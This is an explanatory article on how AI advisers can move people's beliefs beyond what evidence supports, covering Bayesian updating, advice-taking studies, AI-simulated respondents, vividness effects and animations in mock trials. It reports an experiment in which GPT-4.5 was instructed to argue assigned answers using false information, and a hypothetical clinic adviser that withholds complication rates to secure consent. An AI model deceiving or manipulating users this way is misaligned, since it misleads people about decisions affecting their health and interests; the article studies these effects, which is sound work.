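# Persuasive presentation of evidence by AI advisers and how it differs from legitimate advice

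## Advice, evidence and persuasion

An AI adviser is an automated system that gives a person a recommendation and reasons for it, but leaves the decision to them. A chatbot that answers questions about back surgery fits this definition, but a program that approves or refuses loans by itself does not, because there is nobody for it to persuade. People already take serious questions to such systems. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 American adults in June 2026 and found that 34% ever use AI chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons, and 22% use them to learn about treatments.

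Advice can change a person's belief by more or less than the evidence warrants. Evidential support is how far the available evidence should raise or lower a careful person's belief in a claim. Persuasive force is how far a presentation actually changes the recipient's belief or choice. Excess persuasion is the part of a change in belief that goes beyond what the evidence supports. An adviser can cause it without saying anything false, for instance by adding an emotive picture of a recovered patient or the name of a famous hospital. But the same picture might instead help someone understand a result she would otherwise have skipped. Telling which has happened requires first working out what the evidence supports.

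### Bayes' rule and the operation

The usual standard for that is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory about how belief should change when new evidence arrives. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 30% chance is odds of 3 to 7. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule is then one multiplication:

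odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 1 leaves belief unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers it. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) uses the same multiplication as its benchmark for people who work with AI systems. The order in which evidence arrives should therefore not affect a person's final belief.

A patient believes an operation has a 30% chance of helping her. An AI adviser presents a study whose result would occur 60% of the time if the operation helps people like her, and 30% of the time if it does not. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 30, or 2, so her odds double from 3 to 7 to 6 to 7, which is a probability of 6 in 13, or about 46%. Counting cases gives the same answer. In 100 situations like hers, the operation would help in 30, and the study would have this result in 18 of those. It would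 also have this result in 21 of the other 70. The operation would therefore help in 18 of the 39 situations with this result.

But suppose the adviser presents the study with an animation of a woman striding up a hill after surgery, and adds that leading surgeons favour the operation. The patient then puts the chance at 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. That is seven times her starting odds, so she has responded as if the likelihood ratio were 7.

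| | Chance that the operation helps | Odds | Multiple of her starting odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the advice | 30% | 3 to 7 | 1 |
| What the study supports | about 46% | 6 to 7 | 2 |
| After the presentation | 75% | 3 to 1 | 7 |

Her belief rose by 45 percentage points. The study accounts for about 16 of them, and the other 29 are excess persuasion. If she would accept surgery only at better than even odds, she would have declined it based on the study alone, but she accepts it because of how the study was presented.

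The operation may well help her, but persuasion is excessive when it moves her belief further than the evidence supports, whatever the outcome. The calculation must also include everything in the presentation that counts as evidence. If the leading surgeons had formed their view from separate data, and their agreement were 3.5 times as probable if the operation helps as if it doesn't, the combined ratio would be 2 × 3.5 = 7 and the patient would be right to believe 75%. If they had only read the same study, their agreement would add little and should not be counted as new evidence. Bayes' rule also takes her initial 30% as given. If that estimate was too pessimistic, an overstated presentation could leave her closer to a well-informed estimate than a measured one would.

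### Answer, advice, second answer

In the standard experiment on how far advice moves people, a participant answers a question, receives advice, and answers again, so that researchers can compare the two answers. Sniezek and Buckley introduced this set-up as the "judge-advisor system", according to *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*. The judge is the person who decides, and the adviser is typically someone the judge neither meets nor knows.

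*More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment on advice from several AI systems at once, uses the current form of the routine. Participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction about that person and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw an AI's prediction with an explanation in ordinary language, and had to pick out the features the AI had highlighted to show that they had read the explanation. Finally, they made the prediction and rated their confidence again.

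*Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* defines advice as an opinion that someone provides to help another person decide or judge. By that definition, most experiments in the field do not study advice. They are still useful because the difference between a participant's first and second answers directly measures persuasive force. To determine how much of that change was excessive, researchers also need a standard to compare the second answer with, such as the correct answer or a known likelihood ratio.

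In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested persuasion through conversation, using questions with known correct answers. In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them for up to five minutes each with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. The researchers had instructed the model to persuade the student of an assigned answer, using false information if necessary. For the last conversation, they picked a question on which the student felt unsure and had the model argue for the opposite answer. Average confidence on that question went from 21% to 76%, and accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

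By design, the model's side on that last question was right half the time, so the fact that it favoured an answer had a likelihood ratio of 1 and was no evidence for that answer. The students could not have known this, and the arguments themselves might have been informative. But the students' accuracy did not improve, while their confidence rose by 55 points. This is a fairly pure case of excess persuasion, though the conditions favoured it, since the students were unsure and the model was instructed to win.

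### When sound evidence fails to move people

An adviser cannot avoid all this by being dull. If the adviser had given the patient the study as a bare table of figures, she might have glanced at it and moved from 30% to 32%. She would then have responded as if the likelihood ratio were about 1.1. Although nobody had exaggerated anything, her belief would be 14 points below what the evidence supports.

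Researchers have long worried that people give their own estimate too much weight relative to an adviser's, which they call egocentric advice discounting. In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (2022), Bailey, Leon and colleagues pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. Participants moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the description of the adviser suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Whether 48% is too little depends on who knows more, since someone better informed than the adviser should move less. But Bailey and colleagues observe that people lose the benefit of accurate advice if they think it is poor, and are harmed if they rely on inaccurate advice.

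A large experiment on recommendations from an AI shows both errors in the same task. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (data-generating process), Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 Americans photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21. An AI assistant then gave a very plain message, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answer. Across 60,252 pairs of answers, the AI was right 76% of the time. Participants were right 62% of the time before its message and only 66% afterwards.

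The AI's record gives a real likelihood ratio to compare with the invented one. The AI's message was "over" about 83% of the time when the person in the photograph was over 21 and about 30% of the time when the person was under 21, so an "over" message had a likelihood ratio of about 2.8. By Bayes' rule, someone who starts out 45% confident that the person is over 21 should move to about 69%, a rise of 24 points. Participants who started between 40% and 50% rose by about 8 points. Participants who had been nearly sure that the person was under 21 moved too far instead. They started at an average of 2.5% and should have moved to about 7%, but they moved to about 32%.

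So one short message, without imagery or rhetoric, changed some people's judgments too little and others' too much. The benchmark for this is rough. Kovach and colleagues note that there is no unique Bayesian answer for someone who does not know how reliable an adviser is, although they told about half of the participants the AI's hit rates, and those participants behaved much like the rest. The hit rates also describe the whole set of photographs and may not hold for the faces on which a person and the AI disagree. Some participants who were nearly certain may have had too little reason to be, in which case it was sensible for them to become much less confident.

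Professionals neglect good advice too. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave 227 radiologists chest X-rays to assess, with and without an AI's probabilities for each disease. Judged against a panel of five senior specialists, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its probabilities did not improve their diagnoses on average. The radiologists did shift toward the AI's probabilities, but too little according to the model that best fitted their answers. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect; the opposite error, giving the AI too much weight, is automation bias. The radiologists also treated the AI's reading and their own as independent, although both came largely from the same X-ray. This is the same mistake as counting the surgeons' agreement as fresh evidence when they have all read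 the same study.

*Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes two explanations for why people discount advice that would help them, and both may be true. One is that people anchor on their first estimate and adjust too little. The other is that they know their own reasons but not the adviser's, so their own view seems better founded. If the second explanation is right, an adviser who gives a recommendation without the reasons for it makes the problem worse.

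The third experiment by Jones and colleagues supports this. Some participants talked with the AI, while others saw only a single line giving an answer presented as correct, whether or not it was. Among people who initially disagreed with the AI and received no feedback on their performance, 81% adopted a true answer after a conversation, compared with 25% after reading the single line. Feedback made the single line only slightly more persuasive. By the fourth question, when every earlier hint had proved right, participants who disagreed with the hint still adopted it only 28% of the time. The single line lacked both arguments and liveliness, so the comparison cannot separate their effects, but it does show that people can reject a true answer even when it is stated plainly.

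### Error, force, excess and manipulation

The patient's 75% could have come about in several quite different ways, and only some of them are a complaint against the presentation.

The adviser might have made an honest error, such as misreading a table and reporting a likelihood ratio of 7 when the true figure was 2. The patient then reasons correctly from a false report. Her belief is still stronger than the study supports, but the remedy is to correct the number, since a more measured tone would leave the error in place.

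Or the evidence might really be that strong. Several independent trials could have a combined ratio of 7, and an adviser could state them bluntly and return to them each time the patient wavered. The patient would then reach 75% with no excess. An experiment on conspiracy beliefs suggests that this kind of force can come from the evidence itself. In *Just the Facts* (2026), researchers had an AI argue with people about conspiracy theories they believed. When told to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument, the AI reduced belief by about 7 points less than the standard version did. When told to be as brief as it could while still persuading, it gave replies roughly half as long, and its effect did not credibly differ from the standard one. Much of the effect therefore came from facts, and length was unnecessary. But claims that sound factual are not always true. In the first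 experiment by Jones and colleagues, students adopted the model's answer on the last question 82% of the time when it was false and 76% when it was true, a difference small enough to be chance.

Excess persuasion is harder to spot when the adviser does not aim to mislead, because every statement is accurate. The adviser reports the study correctly, at length and in confident prose, and the patient mistakes the fluency for strength of evidence. She may also misread what the adviser recommended. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), a before-and-after study of detail and confidence in AI answers, found a noticeable discrepancy between the position an answer took and the position participants thought it took. In 22.1% of cases, participants did not change their belief. How much a text persuades depends on its reader as well as its wording, so a developer could unintentionally produce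 excess persuasion in some patients and none in others.

Manipulation is influence that works by misleading, pressuring or bypassing a person's judgement, although philosophers dispute the exact definition. If the clinic behind the adviser earned a fee for each operation and set the system to hold back the complication rate until the patient had agreed to a date, that would look like manipulation whatever she ended up believing. She might see through it and stay at 30%, or fear might push her to exactly 46%, the figure that the study would have supported. Manipulation depends on how the influence works, while excess persuasion depends on where the belief ends up relative to the evidence, so either can occur without the other.

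The person receiving the advice cannot easily tell these cases apart. Jones and colleagues asked students who had just dealt with a consistently wrong adviser to rate, on a seven-point scale, how likely it was that the adviser had made mistakes and how likely it was that it had been instructed to argue for wrong answers. The average ratings were 5.7 for mistakes and 5.9 for instructions. The students had noticed that the advice was bad, but they could not say whether it was mistaken or deliberate.

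## What a simulation can and cannot show

A simulation is a run of a model, or a generated depiction, that shows what would happen under stated or unstated assumptions. One example, the animation of the woman striding up a hill, might have come from a mechanical model of the spine that engineers had checked against hundreds of earlier operations, or from a sentence someone typed into a video generator. The two clips could look identical, but how much the patient should learn from the animation depends on how it was made.

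### Four kinds of simulation

Weather forecasters have done more than almost anyone to earn trust in simulation. They divide the atmosphere into a grid, enter the latest measurements of temperature, pressure and wind, and have a computer use the laws of physics to calculate how each cell will change over the next few minutes. The computer repeats this calculation until the forecast extends days ahead. Forecasters have checked their forecasts against the actual weather every day for decades, and since the 1980s the range over which their forecasts are useful has grown by about a day per decade.

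Because measurements are never exact, forecasters also run the model many times from slightly different starting points. If it rains in 30 of 100 runs, they start with a 30% chance of rain, then adjust such figures until rain follows about 30% of the forecasts that give a 30% chance. A weather simulation therefore comes with a record of past outcomes, a test of how much the result depends on the assumptions, and a stated uncertainty that people can check. Someone who dismisses a storm warning because it is "only a model" ignores good evidence. But a record supports a model only for the kind of question it has been checked on. A spine model that correctly predicts whether a screw will hold may not predict whether the patient's pain will stop.

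An adviser may instead offer a personal forecast, which uses data on many earlier patients or customers to produce a figure for one person. Its developers can test it on people whose records they did not use to build it, by checking whether about 46% of the patients who received a forecast of 46% recovered. Passing that test is not enough, because a program that gave every patient the overall average would pass it too. A personal forecast should also be better than the average at distinguishing patients who will recover from those who won't. Its figure should not jump when someone changes the patient's age by a year or slightly alters the definition of recovery. The forecast also needs a range. If the 46% comes from 23 recoveries among 50 similar patients, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 33% to 60%.

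A generated image or video that only depicts a claim has no record to check. A video generator will produce a woman striding or limping, depending on the request, whether or not the operation works, so the clip's likelihood ratio is 1. The patient can check the claim behind the clip and whether the clip matches it. If a typical success means walking to the shops with less pain, a video of her striding up a hill doesn't match. She could also ask for a video of the operation failing, which would probably look just as real.

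Finally, an adviser can use a language model to simulate people, for example by asking it how 1,000 customers would react to a price rise. The obvious test is to ask real customers the same question, and researchers have now run many such comparisons.

### Counting one study twice

The patient started at 30%, and the study raised that to about 46%, or odds of 6 to 7. Suppose the adviser now simulates her recovery, and every number in the simulation comes from that same study. Given the study's result, the simulation would come out the same way whether or not the operation helps her. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and her odds should stay where they are. But if she takes the simulation for a separate finding with a ratio of 3.5, her sum is

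6/7 × 3.5 = 3

which means odds of 3 to 1, or 75%. She has multiplied correctly, but she has counted the same evidence twice. She could have made this mistake with a plain printed number, without any animation.

Running the simulation 10,000 times would average out the random draws inside the program and show more exactly what the study implies, but it would not correct a flaw in the study, which would affect every run. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, compared simulated people's answers to poll questions with real polls. The simulation was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or lower-profile questions, and more data and bigger models did not make it more accurate.

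A simulation's prediction of success warrants a likelihood ratio above 1 when the simulation draws on information that the study did not. Suppose it includes a spine model that its developers tested on other patients. The model predicted success for 70% of the patients whose operations worked and 35% of those whose operations did not, so a prediction of success has a ratio of 2. If the model's errors are unrelated to the study's, this prediction raises the patient's odds of success from 6:7 to 12:7, a probability of about 63%. She needs both percentages to judge how much weight to give the simulation, but often nobody has measured them.

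A simulation can improve her judgement even if it adds no evidence, since a table of figures alone might hardly have changed her belief. Few people can work out what a trial implies for someone of their own age and health. A simulation that does this calculation and brings her to 46% has corrected her belief.

### Detail and probability

Simulations of the future often tell a story, and for the story to come true every event in it has to happen. Suppose an AI adviser recommends that a baker open a second shop, and shows her a video of how it would go. The landlord agrees to the lease, the council approves the oven, she finds a good manager, the morning queue is as long as at her first shop, and she repays the loan within two years. Give each step an 80% chance, assuming that the steps before it have happened. The chance of the whole sequence is

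0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

or about one in three. Of 100 bakers in her position, 80 would get the lease, 64 would also get approval for the oven, 51 would also find the manager, 41 would also have the queue, and 33 would also repay the loan on time. Each added detail makes the shop easier to picture and the story less likely to come true.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called the law behind this the conjunction rule: the probability that two things both happen cannot exceed the probability of either one. They found that people often break this rule because a combination of events can seem more representative, or closer to what they would expect, than one of the events alone. In one experiment, one group of professional analysts estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations, while another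 estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a later suspension of US-Soviet relations. The second group gave higher figures. As the essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, each group saw only one of the statements, so nobody could have taken the shorter one to mean a suspension without an invasion.

Tversky and Kahneman also found that far fewer people make the error when they think in numbers of cases, so an adviser has reason to give the baker the count of 33 in 100 along with the video.

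The 33% applies only to this exact sequence. The shop might also succeed after a slow start or with the second manager the baker hires, so its overall chance of success is higher. A scenario can give her good reason to raise her estimate if it shows her a way to succeed that she had overlooked.

### Stories that fit the facts

An adviser can also persuade someone by explaining facts that she already knows. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, developed a theory of how this works. By a model they mean an account of how the data came about, which gives the probability of the data in each possible state of the world. The persuader cannot change the data, but he can propose a model. The audience compares his model with the one they already hold, and adopts whichever makes the data more probable. They adopt model *m* over model *m′* if

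Pr(*h* | *m*, μ₀) ≥ Pr(*h* | *m′*, μ₀)

Here *h* is the history everyone has seen, and μ₀ is the audience's prior belief about the state of the world. Each side is the average probability of *h* across all possible states, weighted by μ₀.

In their example, an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and his next three succeeded. An investor wants to know the chance that the sixth will succeed. Before seeing any results, the investor thought every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. If all the companies in fact have the same fixed chance of success, the right estimate is the number of successes plus one, divided by the number of companies plus two, which gives 4/7, or 57%. But the entrepreneur tells the investor that this time is different, and that only the last three companies count. By the same formula, three successes out of three give 4/5, or 80%.

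The investor checks which account fits better. If one rate applies to all five companies, the probability of this exact history is 1/60, or 1.7%. If the rate changed after the second company, the probability is that of two failures in a row (1/3) times that of three successes in a row (1/4), which is 1/12, or 8.3%. The history is five times as likely under the false account, so he adopts it.

The investor has overlooked that the entrepreneur chose the turning point after seeing where the failures stopped. A more careful investor would also ask how plausible such a change was beforehand. If he had given it a 5% chance, the better fit would raise the odds from 1:19 to 5:19, or about 21%. Weighing both accounts, he would put the sixth company's chance of success at about 62%. On the 5% assumption, 18 of the 23 points the story added to the first investor's estimate are excess persuasion.

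A persuader cannot convince people of just any story. The better a model fits the data, the less surprising the data are, and unsurprising data give people little reason to change their minds. Schwartzstein and Sunderam point out that nobody could use a single successful free throw to convince a basketball fan that the player is the next LeBron James, since many players make free throws and almost none of them are that good. But more data may not protect the audience, because a longer history gives a persuader more points at which to claim that things changed, and when results are mostly luck, a false story often fits them better than the truth.

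The theory assumes a rather passive audience. They do not come up with their own models, have no prior view of which models are plausible, and do not trust a story less because the teller profits from it. Some real investors are more careful. Schwartzstein and Sunderam report that their main results survive when the audience is more sceptical of biased persuaders, or averages over several models instead of choosing one.

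Most simulations have settings that their builders can adjust. A builder who keeps adjusting them until the simulation reproduces the known facts will get a good fit, and an adviser can then present that fit as proof. A better test compares the simulation's output with outcomes that nobody had seen when the builder chose the settings.

### Language models in the part of people

When a language model simulates people, it is hard to test the simulation fairly against real results, because those results may have been in the model's training data. Researchers call a group of simulated respondents a silicon sample and a simulation of one particular person a digital twin.

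Silicon samples can predict averages well. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, where 1 would be a perfect match in relative size, and were at least as accurate as human forecasters' predictions. Companies have had similar success with products. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a comparison based on 57 surveys about personal-care products. Simulated shoppers ranked the products by how likely people were to buy them, with about 90% of the reliability that real people achieve when they answer twice.

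Predicting what a particular person would answer is much harder. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built digital twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions. They ran 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes, on 1,784 of these people and their twins. They scored accuracy from 0 to 1 by how close each twin's answer was to the person's on the response scale. They also checked whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did the same.

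| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None, with random answers instead of a language model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

A company could truthfully advertise these twins as 75% accurate, even though random answers score 63% and the 500 questions add almost nothing to the accuracy that 14 demographic facts provide. The twins were not much good for estimating averages either. Peng and colleagues calculated that the twins' average answer was about as close to the truth as the average of ten real people would be.

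Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) found in *Item-Mean Surrogates* that predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using language models in all four of their datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. A personal forecast for a patient also has to be more accurate than predicting the average. People's inconsistency limits how well anyone can predict them, but it explains only part of the models' failure. When the same people answered the same questions about four weeks apart, 61% of the variation around the average was stable. Most of the stable part was particular to one person on one question, as when someone likes jazz but dislikes cilantro. The language model recovered about a tenth of that part, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58%. In the data from Peng and colleagues, newer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better.

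Long interviews may make a twin more accurate. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports the best-known favourable result, from Park and colleagues, who built simulated people from interviews. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion, the simulated people scored 0.83, where 1 would mean predicting a person's answers as well as that person repeated them two weeks later. Simulations built from demographic facts alone scored 0.74. On economic games, the interview-based simulations scored only 0.66. Peng and colleagues object that the data are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much the interviews covered the survey's questions.

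A silicon sample can also get the average answer to every question right while combining those answers in ways that real people don't. Suppose half the residents of a town want high taxes and high spending, and the other half want low taxes and low spending. A simulated town where half want low taxes and high spending, and the other half want high taxes and low spending, would have the same totals. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measured how far each real person's full set of answers was from the nearest simulated set. In their main tests, this distance was greater for all six language models than for a program that drew each answer separately, in the proportions that real people gave. The program had the advantage of being fitted to the real answers, but it ignored how one answer related to another.

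The fairest tests fix the predictions before the real answers exist. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,271 people who had taken a Baltimore survey in 2025, and registered their predictions for 22 new questions before the 2026 survey began. The simulation ranked the questions by average answer fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71. It was better at predicting which questions would divide city residents from county residents, with a correlation of 0.88. It could not predict which would divide conservatives from liberals, although the real differences were small and hard for any method to rank. Individual estimates could also be far off. The simulation predicted that 64% of people had opened their windows in the past 24 hours, but the survey found 37.5%.

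Bafna and colleagues therefore recommend using simulated respondents to choose which questions to ask real people. Similarly, a shop with ten slogans could use simulated customers to pick three for a proper trial. The shop would have much less reason to believe an adviser who claimed that a particular customer would stay after a price rise. Bickley, an economist, describes another modest use, in which combining a language model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

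Elections provide a public test of simulated voters. In November 2026, Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reported on forecasts for 14 American Senate races, which the firm had made with GPT-6 and fixed five weeks before the vote. On a standard measure of typical error, the simulation missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points, and polling averages from the same day missed it by 6.4. The simulation picked 9 of the 14 winners, and the polls picked 10. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it had an interest in this result, and 14 races on one day are a small sample. The gap is also modest, but some of the simulation's accuracy came from data on real voters, because the firm had matched its simulated voters to the 2024 election results and to real data on party support.

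The errors also run in different directions. Verasight's simulated voters understated the differences between demographic groups, while *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, found that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate them. An adviser therefore cannot correct the results by shrinking or stretching every gap by a standard amount, and has to check the simulation against real people for the group and question at hand.

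## How vivid presentation changes belief

An AI adviser could give the back-surgery patient her 46% chance of benefit in a line of text, or show it as an animation of a woman her age climbing a hill. Psychologists have tested since the 1970s whether vivid presentations like the animation are more persuasive. The evidence that they are is weaker than expected by advertisers and trial lawyers, who have long taken the effect for granted.

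### What makes information vivid

Most researchers use the definition by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross, who described vivid information as "likely to attract and hold our attention and to excite the imagination" (quoted in Blondé and Girandola, 2016, *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*). Information does this by being emotionally interesting, concrete and easy to picture, and close to the person in time, place or the senses. For example, a story about a neighbour who had back surgery in March and danced at a wedding in June is more vivid than a sentence about average improvement on a disability index.

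This definition describes vividness partly by its effects. If a message counts as vivid only when it holds attention, nobody could discover that vivid messages fail to hold attention. Most experimenters therefore compare features of the message itself, such as a photograph against no photograph or concrete words against abstract ones. Blondé and Girandola counted 12 kinds of comparison. Some of them change more than the vividness. When an experimenter replaces statistics with one patient's story, for example, the two groups receive different evidence as well as different styles.

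Nisbett and Ross and later researchers proposed several ways vividness could persuade. A patient who would skip a table of figures might watch an animation to the end. She might also remember it better, so that when she decides a week later, she easily recalls the woman on the hill. People tend to think an outcome is more likely when examples of it come to mind easily. The animation might also lead her to picture herself on the hill, or to spend longer thinking about the operation.

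These mechanisms affect the accuracy of her belief differently. Attention and extra thought could raise her estimate to 46% when it would otherwise have stayed near 30%. Easy recall is riskier, because she is more likely to remember the hill than the fact that the operation did nothing in 21 of the 39 situations with the same study result.

The evidence that vividness changes belief through memory is mixed. Blondé and Girandola describe an experiment by Reyes, Thompson and Bower (1980) in which vividness affected people's judgments only after a delay, as the memory account predicts. But when Shedler and Manis (1986) added photographs to a message, both what people remembered and what they concluded changed, and a statistical analysis suggested that the memories had not caused the conclusions.

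### A long dispute over a small effect

In 1982 Taylor and Thompson reviewed the laboratory experiments and judged that the vividness effect was "weak if existent at all". They gave two explanations for the poor results. Researchers had made messages vivid in too many different and imprecise ways. Laboratory participants also usually see only one message and know that they should attend to it, so a vivid message doesn't have to compete for their attention. A patient reading her phone in a waiting room has other things competing for hers.

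Kisielius and Sternthal (1986), in *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, offered a theory that could explain why vividness sometimes helps persuasion, sometimes harms it and sometimes has no effect. They proposed that vividness affects attitudes by bringing information to mind, and that its effect depends on whether that information is favourable. An animation of back surgery might remind one patient of a friend who recovered and another of an uncle who never did. The animation would encourage the first patient and discourage the second, and the average effect could be zero. Their earlier experiments, in *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments*, had supported this view.

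Collins, Taylor, Wood and Thompson (1988) offered an explanation of why so many people believe in the vividness effect anyway. In two experiments, participants rated vivid messages as more persuasive, but their attitudes changed no more than those of people who received plain ones. If that result holds generally, a company can't find out whether a picture changes customers' minds by asking them whether it would.

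Frey and Eagly (1993) then tested the idea about competition for attention. They played people vivid or plain recordings and either told them to concentrate on the message or left them free to attend to other things. Without the instruction to concentrate, people found the vivid recording less persuasive than the plain one, although the idea predicts that vividness should help most in that condition. A second experiment gave the same result. One recording argued that airlines should not publicise terrorist threats, because publicity gives terrorists what they want. The vivid version called the terrorists "these foaming martyrs". Smith and Shaffer, in *Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing*, point out that a listener who pictures such terrorists probably wants to know about a threat to her flight, contrary to the recording's argument.

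In experiments published in 2000, Smith and Shaffer tested whether it matters that imagery fits the message. They gave 45 students a text about the dangers of smoking, drinking and overeating. The plain version mentioned that alcohol slows reactions and makes accidents more likely. One vivid version spoke of "bloody, bone-crushing accidents", and another of reactions slowing to a snail's pace. Students who read about bloody accidents later recalled an average of 6.5 arguments. The other two groups each recalled an average of 4.2, so the snail imagery did not improve recall over the plain version.

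Their second experiment is more relevant to excess persuasion because it varied the quality of the arguments. People who think carefully about a message should agree more with strong arguments and less with weak ones. Smith and Shaffer found that vivid but distracting images could reduce this careful processing compared with a plain message. An irrelevant picture might therefore make people worse at telling good advice from bad without changing the average amount of persuasion, so an experiment that measured only the average would not detect the harm.

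In 2016, Blondé and Girandola pooled 43 experiments on vivid messages, with 7,575 participants, and found an average effect of d = 0.31 on attitudes and d = 0.39 on what people said they intended to do. Here, d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. If patients rated an operation on a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5, a d of 0.31 would mean that those who saw the vivid message rated it about half a point higher than those who saw the plain one. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the vivid group would be more favourable than one from the plain group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if vividness had no effect.

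Even this modest figure depends on which experiments go into it:

| Experiments included | Effect on attitudes (d) | Effect on intentions (d) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Without those with small samples | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Without those with extreme results | 0.17 | 0.22 |

Blondé and Girandola regard these checks as confirming their conclusion, and in every row the effect is reliably above zero. But removing a few extreme results cuts it almost in half, and even the full figure may be too high. Blondé and Girandola had to leave out experiments that reported a non-significant result without giving the averages, and these would probably have lowered the estimate. In a plot of the results, the small experiments fell mostly on one side of the average, a common sign that unsuccessful experiments have gone unpublished. Formal tests for this bias narrowly missed the usual threshold (p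 = 0.07 and 0.09), so Blondé and Girandola's conclusion that it was unlikely seems too strong.

Effects on attitudes also varied widely between experiments, from d = −0.46, where vividness made the message less persuasive, to d = 1.82, in a 40-student experiment that used animated graphics. Chance would explain about a quarter of the variation between results. The effect was larger when people remembered more of the message and when the topic was pleasant, although some of these comparisons rest on fewer than ten experiments.

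Whether the vivid details fitted the argument made no detectable difference, but this may not contradict Smith and Shaffer. If fitting details make people think harder, they should raise agreement with strong arguments and lower it with weak ones, and these effects would tend to cancel in a meta-analysis that mixes the two kinds.

So Taylor and Thompson were too doubtful that the effect exists, but roughly right about its size. Nobody could use the average effect to predict how a particular animation will affect a particular patient. Because an attitude has no correct value, these experiments measure how strongly a presentation persuades people but don't show how much of that persuasion was excessive.

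### Animations in court

Mock trials come closer to measuring whether vivid presentation persuades people more than it should, because the verdict can be compared with the evidence in the case file. Lawyers have worried about animations for decades. *Seeing Is Believing; or Is It?* (Bennett, Leibman and Fetter) quotes the warning that a jury "may give undue weight" to an animated reconstruction.

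*Animating justice?* (Norris, 2010) describes one of the first experiments on the question, by Kassin and Dunn (1997). Mock jurors considered a death that might have been an accident or a suicide. The body lay either 5 to 10 feet from a building, which suggested a fall, or 20 to 25 feet away, which suggested a jump. An animation either matched this physical evidence or contradicted it. When it matched, it helped jurors reach the conclusion the evidence supported. When it contradicted the evidence, a number of jurors came to believe that someone who merely fell could land 20 to 25 feet away.

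A short calculation shows that this is badly wrong. A fall from 15 metres takes about 1.7 seconds. To land 20 to 25 feet out, a person would have to leave the edge at roughly 3.5 to 4.4 metres per second, which is a running pace. Landing 5 to 10 feet out takes at most a fast walk. Few jurors could do this sum in their heads, so they relied on the animation for the physics. They had some reason to trust it, since a properly tested simulation would be good evidence about where a falling body lands, but an animator can make a body land anywhere.

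*A study of the persuasiveness of animation*, a thesis from Iowa State University, reports a more reassuring result. In its mock trial, a woman had shot her husband, and the physical evidence was the bullet's path through his body. Jurors saw an animation, still images from it, or no images. When the pictures fitted the bullet's path and favoured the prosecution, the animation increased jurors' confidence that the killing was intentional, but the stills did not. When the pictures contradicted the bullet's path and favoured the defence, neither the animation nor the stills made a significant difference.

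A later experiment found less resistance. Its 238 undergraduates read the transcript of a fictitious murder trial and received the defendant's testimony on its own, with still pictures, or with an animation of his version of events. Other testimony supported him in half of the transcripts and contradicted him in the rest. The animation multiplied the odds of acquittal by about five across both versions of the case. If 20 in 100 jurors would have acquitted without it, an effect of that size would raise the number to about 56.

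The animation showed only what the defendant had also described in words. The extra acquittals may have been good judgments in the version where other testimony supported him, because jurors finally understood his account, but they look like excess persuasion in the version where it contradicted him. It is hard to say why the jurors in the Iowa thesis resisted and these did not. Perhaps people hold on to evidence about a bullet's path more firmly than to a witness's testimony, but neither experiment tested that. The jurors in both experiments also weren't judging a real defendant.

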